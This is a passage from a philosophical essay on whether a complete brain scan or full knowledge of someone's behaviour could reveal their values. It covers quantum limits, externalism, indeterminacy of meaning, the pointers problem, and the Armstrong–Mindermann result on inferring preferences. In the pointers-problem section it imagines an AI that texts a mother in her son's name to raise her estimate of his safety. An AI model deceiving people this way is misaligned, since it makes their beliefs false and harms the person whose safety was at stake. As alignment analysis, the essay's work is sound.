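Δv ≥ ħ/(2mΔx) ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/(2 × 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ m/s

That is 1.5 micrometres a second. But the vesicle is already moving because molecules keep hitting it. At body temperature its typical thermal speed in any one direction is √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. This comes to about 0.35 metres a second, more than 200,000 times the minimum disturbance. The surrounding fluid would also stop the extra motion in roughly a ten-billionth of a second, before it had carried the vesicle the width of a proton.

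The uncertainty principle therefore doesn't prevent anyone from finding out where the vesicles are. Even for a single sodium ion, the minimum disturbance is small compared with thermal motion. Locating the ion to a tenth of a nanometre disturbs its speed by at least 14 metres a second, while heat already gives it a speed of about 340. A real instrument would disturb the tissue far more than these minimums, mostly by heating or damaging it, but those are engineering problems of the kind Aaronson sets aside.

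The calculation implies that an observer could get the vesicle's position without copying its complete quantum state, which the no-cloning theorem still rules out. Position is the sort of detail a synapse plausibly depends on. A defender of the quantum view would have to show that thinking depends on much finer detail.

### Does the brain keep quantum states long enough to use them?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the mind depends on quantum computations in microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside cells that help them keep their shape. Such computations need superpositions that last, and the main threat to these is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings.

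Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly superpositions in the brain are destroyed. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. A water molecule that bounces off one of these ions destroys the superposition by carrying away enough information to show which side the ion is on. A superposition of a single ion would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them is enough, so the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark estimated a longer time for microtubules, 10⁻¹³ seconds, but this is still far shorter than the hundredth of a second to a second that speech and thought take. He concluded that for the purposes of thinking the brain is a classical system.

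Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but disputed Tegmark's estimate of how long superpositions last in microtubules. They said he had analysed the wrong model, with an electrical disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, while theirs involved proteins whose atomic nuclei shift by about the width of a nucleus. With this and other corrections, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and up to a tenth of a second if water around the microtubules is ordered so that it shields them. They also objected that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the reverse of what they expected. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 re-examination, argues that their criticism contains a mistake about the temperature regime.

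Other replies accept that decoherence is fast but deny that this rules out a role for quantum physics in the brain. The physicist Henry Stapp replied in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), that his own theory of how thoughts affect the brain relies on strong decoherence, so fast decoherence can't refute it. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, agreed that Tegmark had ruled out neural networks as quantum computers, but argued that a system must meet other conditions besides decoherence to count as classical.

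This exchange ran from 1999 to 2004. If an experiment found long-lasting quantum states in microtubules, Tegmark's figure for them would be wrong, but that alone wouldn't show that the states had anything to do with what a person wants. Tegmark's estimates don't refute Aaronson, who cites them himself as a reason to think the brain isn't a quantum computer. A freebit only has to reach the brain and tip a neuron over its threshold, so it doesn't need to survive there for long.

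Fast decoherence helps anyone trying to read a brain. The collisions that destroy a superposition also spread information about the neuron into its surroundings, so many different instruments could detect whether it fired without changing that fact. Aaronson calls such facts macrofacts, and the no-cloning theorem does not prevent anyone from reading them.

### From choices to values

Suppose Aaronson's picture is right and a freebit decides whether the dieter takes the cake at the party. No observer could predict the choice or even give exact odds, but an observer could still know that the dieter likes cake, wants to lose weight and is torn between the two. A photon from the early universe can only tip a decision that the rest of the brain has left nearly balanced. It would not make the dieter eat cake they knew was poisoned.

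Aaronson accepts that much of what people do is stable in this way. He thinks it vanishingly unlikely that the head of General Motors will come to work naked tomorrow, and he notes that if people were completely unpredictable, it would make no sense to talk about their character. Values are closer to character than to single choices. The gerbil's movements might decide which of two films the AI recommends, but studying the gerbil would not help anyone learn what the AI was trying to do.

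There is also a reason to think a lasting value couldn't be a freebit. The wish to lose weight affects what the dieter orders, buys and says over many months. A single unknown qubit can't do this and remain unknown. When the brain first amplifies the qubit into a choice, it in effect measures it. Afterwards, the qubit either holds an ordinary readable result or has lost its connection to the original state. The brain could use a fresh freebit for each meal, but then a stable feature of the brain would have to make the choices agree with one another, and an observer could look for that feature.

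Copy-protected quantum software is a possible exception, because its users can run it many times without being able to copy it. If the dieter's values were stored like that, a scan might miss them. But the brain would have to keep a delicate quantum state intact for years, and Tegmark's estimates count against that, though not against freebits. The dieter's friends could also learn a lot about such values by offering cake and seeing whether the dieter eats it.

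The quantum view is stronger for values that people don't have yet. Aaronson mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Kane that people are truly free only in a few "self-forming" actions that help define who they are, and run on autopilot the rest of the time. If a freebit decided whether the dieter left a job to train as a pastry chef, it might also affect what the dieter cared about ten years later. A perfect scan today couldn't then predict those later values. This would be a problem for plans such as Yudkowsky's that depend on working out what people would want after they had changed. Such a plan could still look for conclusions that most of the possible later selves share.

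The weight-loss drug is a harder case, because the dieter has never thought about it. If the dieter's reasons clearly favour one answer, a freebit is unlikely to change it, and an observer who understood those reasons could predict it. If the reasons are so evenly balanced that one photon would determine the answer, a scan could reveal that balance but not which answer the dieter would eventually give. The balance seems a more accurate account of the dieter's present values than either answer would be.

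## The view that a brain state alone does not fix what a thought is about

Suppose a scanner could record every synapse and spike in a mother's brain while she worries about her children and wants them to be safe. The recording would include whatever makes her look up when a car brakes hard outside, but not the children. Externalists think it would leave out part of what her wish is about. Other philosophers make the stronger claim that even all the facts about a person, inside and outside the head, fit more than one interpretation of what that person means. Neither claim depends on limits to measurement.

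### Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Many people there speak English, but the liquid they call "water" has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures, it looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water.

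Putnam imagined two speakers in 1750, when nobody on Earth or Twin Earth knew the chemistry of the liquid they called "water". Oscar₁, a typical speaker on Earth, and Oscar₂, his counterpart on Twin Earth, were alike in appearance, feelings and thoughts. But Oscar₁'s word "water" was true of H₂O, while Oscar₂'s was true of XYZ. A word's extension is the set of things it is true of. The two men were in the same psychological state and their words had different extensions, so the state alone didn't determine the extension.

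Putnam argued that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than covering both liquids until chemists narrowed it. In his account, people explain "water" by pointing at some, and mean whatever is the same liquid as that, though finding out what counts as the same liquid can take a lot of science. If Oscar₁ had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet correct.

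Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars couldn't be exact physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were the same, yet his word "elm" still meant elms. He then imagined a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself on a planet where the two words are switched. The duplicate means beeches when he says "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

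The mother could have a duplicate too, with duplicate children. Each woman wants her own children to be safe, and neither has heard of the other family. If a flood could spare only one pair of children, the two women would want different outcomes. Their scans would still be identical, so a scan alone could not show which children each woman's wish is about.

### Other people's words

Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the contents of beliefs and other attitudes also depend on surroundings, including how other people use language. (As Dierig describes in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Burge later adapted Twin Earth itself to beliefs, such as Oscar's belief that there is water within a kilometre.)

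Burge imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he gives up the belief. Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Up to the conversation with the doctor, the man's body and the words he hears and says are the same in both cases. Burge argues that the second patient has no beliefs about arthritis at all, because his word doesn't mean arthritis and he has had no other way to pick up the notion. Burge concludes that the two patients' thoughts differ in content because their communities differ.

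Burge's two patients have the same physical history from birth, so even the lifelong cerebroscope recordings that Steven Rose asked for would be identical for both.

What a wish is about can depend in the same way on how other people use a word. Suppose the mother wants to keep her children away from asbestos, and wrongly thinks that all fluffy loft insulation is asbestos. If a builder told her that the loft contained only glass wool, she would be relieved and leave it there. Her duplicate lives in a community that uses "asbestos" for all fibrous insulation, so the builder there would tell her to get rid of it. The two women's brains match until the builder speaks, so a brain scan would not show whether the wish covers glass wool.

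*Must Psychology Be Individualistic* gives Burge's conclusion as the claim that the content of beliefs and desires does not supervene on facts about the individual alone. It also calls externalism the received view in semantics. Externalists still disagree about how to describe the result. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's collected essays, argues that Putnam's slogan is misleading. It reads Burge as holding that contents are in the head but are determined partly by things outside it. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point using sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

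### Measuring the surroundings as well

The plain reply to both arguments is that an observer can measure the surroundings too. If *b* is the state of the brain and *c* is the person's surroundings and history, externalists deny that values are a function of *b* alone. They can still accept that

*V* = *f*(*b*, *c*)

In each of these examples, someone could measure *c*. A chemist could analyse the liquid, a linguist could study how people use "asbestos", and an observer could follow the mother to the school gate. Reading out what a thought is about therefore requires measuring more than the brain, but it is still possible.

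Identifying what a thought is about can fail when the relevant history has left no trace. A woman who gave up a baby for adoption forty years ago may still want that child to be safe. If the agency burned its records, neither her brain nor the archives would show who the child is now. A DNA test might identify the child, but some histories leave no such evidence.

Other philosophers reply that the brain does determine one kind of content, called narrow content, which duplicates share. It can be defined as a function *n* that takes a set of surroundings and gives the ordinary content a thought would have there. For the mother's wish, *n*(Earth) is about her children and *n*(Twin Earth) is about the other pair. A good enough interpreter could get *n* from a brain scan, and would then only need to know where she lives to work out what her wish is about.

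In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls David Lewis's theory of content the most explicit and well-developed internalist theory he knows. Lewis defended narrow content in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) with the example of Pierre, who has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. Because that city is London, Pierre believes that London is pretty. If Bristol had been the city he heard called "Londres", he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, with no difference in his psychology. Lewis wanted to describe the belief that governs behaviour, and he thought that brain states and their causal roles determine it.

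Putnam doubted that psychologists could explain much using only states that depend on nothing outside the head. Even jealousy doesn't qualify, because one person can be jealous of another only if the other exists. A psychologist limited to such states would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations. This limit matters less for reading intentions from the brain than for a theory of the mind, since someone who wants to help the mother can also consider her surroundings.

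Researchers who train decoders already rely on a person's surroundings, because they label brain activity by what is on the screen. A decoder trained on Earth would presumably label Oscar₂'s thought "water", and would be wrong because his surroundings differ from those it was trained in. Rathkopf and colleagues separate the quality of mind reading from whether it occurs at all, and propose a metric for quality. On such a graded view, a reading that gets the mother's worry right but does not settle the part about the glass wool would be incomplete, but it would still be mind reading.

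### When every fact fits two meanings

W. V. Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) assumes that every measurement is already available, so measuring more doesn't answer it. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to make any guess about "gavagai" fit the answer.

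Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further physical fact, including anything a brain scan could reveal, makes one manual correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this as a denial that there is one correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

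This kind of indeterminacy looks fairly harmless for the mother's wish, because Quine's alternatives agree in every situation that a speaker could notice. Whether she wants her children to be safe or wants every undetached part of them to be safe, anyone who protects the children fulfills her wish.

Saul Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is more troubling, because his alternatives disagree in new cases. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

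*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The person is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic replies that the person always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. The person might appeal to a rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

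A scanner could show that the person's brain was already set up to answer 125. Kripke gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Brains are finite, and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so there is no answer the person would give for them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, a scan would predict the wrong sums as well as the right ones, but it wouldn't mark which were wrong. What people mean determines what they *should* say, and the scan shows only what they would say. (The proof that the same behaviour fits many different goals exploits a similar gap.)

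The same can be true of values. Suppose a hospital mixed up two newborn girls, and a mother has unknowingly brought up another couple's daughter. Her wish for her daughter's safety has so far fitted "the girl I gave birth to" and "the girl I brought up" equally well, because she has never had a reason to separate them. Someone who knew the contents of her brain and the hospital's records might still be unable to say which girl the wish had been about. They could use a scan to predict what she would say when she found out, but her answer might reflect shock, and she might change her mind a year later.

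Kripke's argument applies to speech as much as to scans. If it showed that a scan could not reveal what the mother wanted, it would also show that she could not tell anyone. People can tell each other such things, at least well enough to collect the right child from school. Kripke described a "sceptical solution", on which people may properly say that someone means plus if that person's answers agree with the community's, and an observer could check whether they agree.

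### How all the physical facts might fix a mind

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave a more optimistic account. He supposed that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his physical history and the light and sound he absorbs, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He took supervenience for granted. His answer was that the right interpretation is the one that best satisfies six principles:

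- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have in his place, given his life.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects others to do the same.
- **Generativity:** the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation:** his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
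- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours.

Suppose the mother runs into the road after her son. She may want to save him, or she may not care about him and want a car to hit her. Either desire could make running rational, but charity counts heavily against the second, as does nearly everything else she does. Similarly, generativity favours plus over quus because plus is simpler. Kripke objected to appeals to simplicity because simplicity helps people choose between theories about a fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact. Lewis can reply that principles like these define what belief, desire and meaning are, so that fitting them best is all there is to meaning plus. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that definition is acceptable.

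Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, because no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and different compromises can be equally good. His examples included the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and the dieter at the birthday party seems a milder case. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

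Charity poses a problem for reading values from physical facts, because the interpreter has to start from some view of what people ought to want. An interpreter who thinks children should climb trees might read the mother's hovering as anxiety that she would be glad to lose, while a more cautious interpreter might read it as a considered value. An AI that used Lewis's method would need fairly sensible values of its own before it could work out anyone else's.

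In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis also decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. A certain hardware state in one model of Texas Instruments calculator means that a particular number is in register 17. In a defective calculator, the same state may do something different, but Lewis thought it still means that the number is in the register, because that is its role in the model generally. By the same reasoning, what a state of the mother's brain means depends partly on its role in other people. An interpreter who scanned only her brain might misread the state, and would need to scan other people as well.

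### Would there be sentences to read?

Even if the facts fix what she wants, they may not be stored in a form that anyone could look up. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, considered the idea that a brain stores beliefs as sentences in its own code. In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, he illustrated it with the belief that giraffes are mammals, which would be stored as a link between a mental word for giraffes and one for mammals. If this were right, a scientist could learn the code from beliefs that people express and then read the ones they hide.

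The essay, which Dennett reprinted in *Brainstorms*, describes an art critic called Sam who praises his son's bad paintings until his own death. Sam may know they are bad and be lying out of love, or his love may keep him from seeing that they are bad. He would behave the same way in either case. Most people feel that one of these explanations must be true, and that a scientist could in principle find out which by examining Sam's brain.

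Dennett admitted that he couldn't prove the idea incoherent, but he raised several difficulties. One is that a belief can't be written into a brain by itself. Suppose a scientist rewires Tom to believe that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom either realises that he has no brother or insists that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. He doesn't have the new belief in either case. To give him that belief, the scientist would have to add many others that fit with it. A wish for one's children to be safe would need even more support, including beliefs about who the children are and what can hurt them.

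People also have too many beliefs to store one by one. Dennett believed that salt isn't sugar, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. Likewise, the mother doesn't want a piano to fall on her children, though she may never have thought about it. A brain could store a core of sentences and derive the rest, but the mechanism that derives them would need information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If the brain stored that information as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to use them, and so on without end. Dennett concluded that brains must hold at least some information in a form other than sentences.

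That form might have no system an outsider could learn. He compared two ways to represent numbers with a row of nine light bulbs, which can show 512 patterns. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who has seen a few can work out the others. If somebody assigns numbers to patterns at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but an outsider has to learn each pattern separately. If the brain used the second kind of code, a decoder of values couldn't extrapolate from labelled outcomes to ones the person has never considered.

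Dennett thought it more plausible that the brain uses something like sentences for judgments, the definite thoughts that occur to people one at a time. Reading those sentences still might not reveal what a person believes. If Sam's last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, he could have been deceiving himself. A mother might sincerely think that her son's motorcycle is safe enough, yet still lie awake until he gets home.

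These arguments count against reading values by looking up each brain state in a list. They count much less against an interpreter who works out what each state does in the brain as a whole, which is the alternative Dennett describes. He added that where two interpretations predict the same behaviour, there is no fact about which is right. That conclusion seems premature, because if Sam's brain had to suppress an honest verdict every time he praised a painting, most people would take this as evidence that he was lying, even if his behaviour never revealed it.

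### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a related problem in *The Pointers Problem*, a LessWrong post from 2020. He thought it was the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with what people want. In his simplified model, a person chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *X* is a set of variables in the person's model of the world, *u* measures how good each combination is, and E is the average according to the person's own beliefs. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, the mother reads in a text message that her son has arrived at school and infers that he is safe.

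A mother cares about whether her son is safe, not about her estimate of his safety. An AI that learned to raise her estimate could text her every morning in her son's name, even if he weren't safe. To avoid this, the AI has to find what the variable for his safety in her mental model refers to in the world. This seems possible for her son's safety, but Wentworth pointed out that some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, their variable refers to nothing.

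Suppose the mother also believes in the evil eye, and her toddler wears an amulet against it on a cord round the neck. Let *B* be 1 if the child avoids physical injury and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be 1 if the child escapes the evil eye and 0 otherwise. Her values are

*u* = 100*B* + 10*E*

An AI is deciding whether to recommend taking off the cord, which could strangle the child. The mother and the AI agree that this would raise the chance of avoiding injury by one percentage point, which is worth 100 × 0.01 = 1. She also thinks it would lower the chance of escaping the evil eye from 0.9 to 0.6, which costs 10 × 0.3 = 3. The AI's own model of the world contains cords and necks but no evil eye, so it has to decide what to do about *E*:

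| How the AI treats *E* | Effect of taking off the cord |
|---|---|
| Drops it, since there is no evil eye | +1 |
| Uses the mother's own beliefs about it | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Takes it to mean wearing the amulet | 1 − 10 = −9 |

A perfect scan, perfectly interpreted, would give the AI every number in the mother's model but would not determine which row to use. The AI would know what she means by "the evil eye", much as an anthropologist would. If it adopts her model, it also adopts her mistakes, including any about medicine. If it keeps its own, part of what she values is undefined in that model. Putnam's speakers in 1750 were better off because they could point to samples of water, and chemists could eventually find out what water was.

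Brain data could still help with another part of the problem. Wentworth noted that behaviour reveals nothing about how much people value things their choices don't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. The mother may care about children on the other side of the world without ever being able to do anything for them, and a brain scan might reveal that she does.

The AI could also look at how she responds when she learns that something she cared about doesn't exist, which happens to people fairly often. She might say that she only wanted to protect her child from harm, and take off the cord. Or she might say that the amulet was her grandmother's, and pin it to the child's coat.

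## The view that a complete scan would still fit many different values

Suppose an observer has a complete scan of the dieter at the birthday party and knows what each of the dieter's thoughts is about. The observer can predict that the dieter will eat the cake and regret it the next morning. To say what the dieter values, the observer still has to decide whether the eating or the regret was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle questions like this, and that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several theories fit the same facts, can't settle them either.

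Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. Researchers in this field usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But a dieter who gives in at every party isn't slipping at random, and a program built on that assumption will infer that the dieter cares more about cake than about weight. To do better, the program has to infer both what the dieter wants and how the dieter goes wrong in pursuing it.

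### Policies, rewards and planners

A policy, π, lists what a person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent how much the person wants it. Here the numbers run from −1 to 1. A planner, *p*, is the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy if

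*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more watching would add nothing. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the policy also covers the dieter's regret the next morning and any answer the dieter would give to a questionnaire.

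Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Then *p*(*R*) = π, whatever *R* is.

They call this proof trivial, but it means that no behaviour rules out any reward function. The dieter might want to lose weight, gain weight or achieve something unrelated to food. Each of these goals, if pursued badly in a particular way, would lead to exactly what the dieter does.

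Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither a person's choices nor their ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. Some others disappear if the observer can watch someone who chooses perfectly in enough different environments. The ambiguity about planners may remain, because a biased person may be biased in every environment.

### Three readings of one slice of cake

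The dieter has a slice of cake within reach and can eat it or leave it. The policy is to eat it. Three very different readings fit:

| Reading | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake and acts well on it | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Wants to avoid cake and always acts against that | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
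| Wants nothing and simply eats | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are |

The same recipes work for a whole life. The first reading assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and uses a "greedy" planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The second reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that takes the lowest. The third sets every reward to 0 and uses the planner from the proof.

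A fourth reading is also compatible, and most people would prefer it. In this reading, the dieter enjoys cake but cares more about losing weight, and overvalues immediate pleasures. An AI that accepted the first reading would help the dieter do what they were going to do anyway. If it accepted the second, it would work against everything the dieter had ever chosen, and if it accepted the third, it would have no reason to help.

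### The cost of a wrong guess

An AI that can't tell which reading is right might try to act cautiously, so that no reading makes its actions very bad. There is a limit to how well this can work. Let α be the AI's own policy and *V*(α, *R*) the total reward, on average, that α earns by the standard of *R*. The regret of α is how far it falls short of the best available policy:

Reg(α, *R*) = max *V*(α′, *R*) − *V*(α, *R*), where the maximum is over all policies α′

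Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied AI systems that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. By the first theorem, every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, including that one.

The argument uses the reward function *R* with the largest gap, *M*, between the best and worst policies. If the AI's policy falls in the lower half of that gap, its regret under *R* is at least *M*/2. Otherwise, its regret under −*R* is at least *M*/2, because negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies.

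Suppose an AI must decide whether to serve the dieter cake, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice −1. If it serves cake when the dieter wanted none, its regret is 2, the highest possible. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whether or not the dieter wanted cake, and no other method guarantees a lower expected regret.

This claim is about the worst case, in which every reward function is a serious possibility, including the one about the frogs. Someone who judges some goals less likely than others can do better, but then has to explain where that judgment comes from.

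### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible reading

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Christiano did when he defined his mathematical volunteer.

Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy. That takes only one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each reading in the table is the policy plus a few short instructions. The planner for someone who wants nothing is "follow the policy". The reward function for someone who wants whatever they do is "1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0", and the greedy planner that goes with it needs only a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If the policy took a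 billion bits to write down, all three readings might take a billion and a few hundred, and no compatible pair could be more than a few hundred bits shorter.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible reading was the single character "0" and every other reading was enormously long. The proof therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations used in the proof have short programs. "Reasonable" has no agreed general definition, though any ordinary language would probably qualify.

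A goal and its exact opposite also come out about equally simple. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Reversing the sensible reading of the dieter gives one in which the dieter dislikes cake and wants to gain weight, but has a planner that gets everything backwards. Every salad the dieter ate then counts as a failure, and the slice of cake at the party as a rare success. This reading predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one and needs only two extra minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner.

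Two readings of about equal length can still differ by a few bits, and that difference can matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, a reading that is five bits longer gets one thirty-second as much weight. But the proof doesn't show which reading is longer, because someone who started with the backwards reading would need two minus signs to reach the sensible one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the reading in which the dieter wants nothing, because that program runs about as fast as the policy does. The other two readings also remain if the planner can inspect the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work, because each reading in the table has an extremely simple planner or an extremely simple reward function.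 Requiring the two to be about equally complex still allows a reading that divides situations in half, so that the dieter wants nothing when indoors and, when outdoors, wants to do exactly what they do.

### Is the sensible reading really more complicated?

The claims so far are all proven, given a reasonable language. But the proofs allow that the sensible reading could be as simple as the three in the table, or even slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complicated. They can't prove this without a precise definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already.

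Their main reason is that a sensible reading contains a lot of information about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, an example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgment towards it. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible reading would have to include how far anchoring distorts each decision a person makes, along with the effects of every other bias. The readings in the table need almost none of this information, because the person never makes a mistake on the first and third and always makes the worst one on the second.

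They also point out that people disagree about what is sensible. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Study participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. A sensible reading would therefore contain information about whoever produced it as well as about the policy. Philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

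A critic on LessWrong argued that these reasons would also count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and silly pairs are possible there too, such as an empty universe with the single law "everything that happens, happens". The real laws are complicated and physicists haven't finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic added that the sensible reading of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, if the brain works that way.

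Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, so one with unlimited data and computing power would be finished. Someone looking for preferences could predict everything a person does and still have to divide the behaviour into goals and mistakes. He also compared the sensible interpretation to a compressed file that unpacks into both the person's behaviour and a detailed description of their biases. Such a file must be bigger than one that contains only the behaviour, unless there is an easy way to work out the biases from the behaviour. The critic thought this assumed the conclusion, since there might be an easy way. Armstrong agreed it was possible but said nobody had found one.

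The critic seems right that the conjecture is open. If it is false, the three readings in the table would be less worrying. The result about opposite goals would still hold, because it starts from the sensible reading and doesn't depend on how complicated that reading is.

### Supplying what observation can't

People routinely judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree with one another. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a person's real goal or as a mistake. One example would be that regret the next morning is better evidence of a person's real goal than appetite at the party.

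Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" version gives an AI unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, which is roughly what an emulation of the dieter would provide. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought even this problem was wide open.

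Christiano pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate that person. An AI that imitated the dieter would eat the cake. To do better, it needs a model of the dieter's mistakes to determine what to do differently and what to keep. He called this model "the main affair". More data won't improve it the way data usually improves a model's accuracy, because nothing in the data marks which choices were mistakes.

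He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains. For example, an AI can assume that a driver wants to reach a destination and sometimes steers a little badly. He doubted that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thought it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what people hoped to learn. He also thought that progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also challenges the assumption that human behaviour approximately maximises any reward function.

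More recent work mostly assumes a planner and asks how much behaviour reveals after that. One common assumption is that people choose noisily, so they often pick an option that is slightly worse than the best but rarely one that is much worse. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains unknown even then. Let *s* be the present situation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next situation, and β the discount on rewards that come one step later. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward functions *r* and

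*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

lead to the same behaviour, where E is the average over what might happen next. Suppose Φ is 5 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Then *r*′ adds 5β points for walking into the kitchen and takes away 5 points on the next step, which starts there. Because of the discount, that later loss is worth 5β points at the time of walking in, so the two cancel and the dieter's choices stay the same. But they cancel only if walking to the kitchen gets the dieter into the kitchen. If an AI inferred *r*′ and somebody then locked the door, it would conclude that the dieter enjoyed walking into locked doors.

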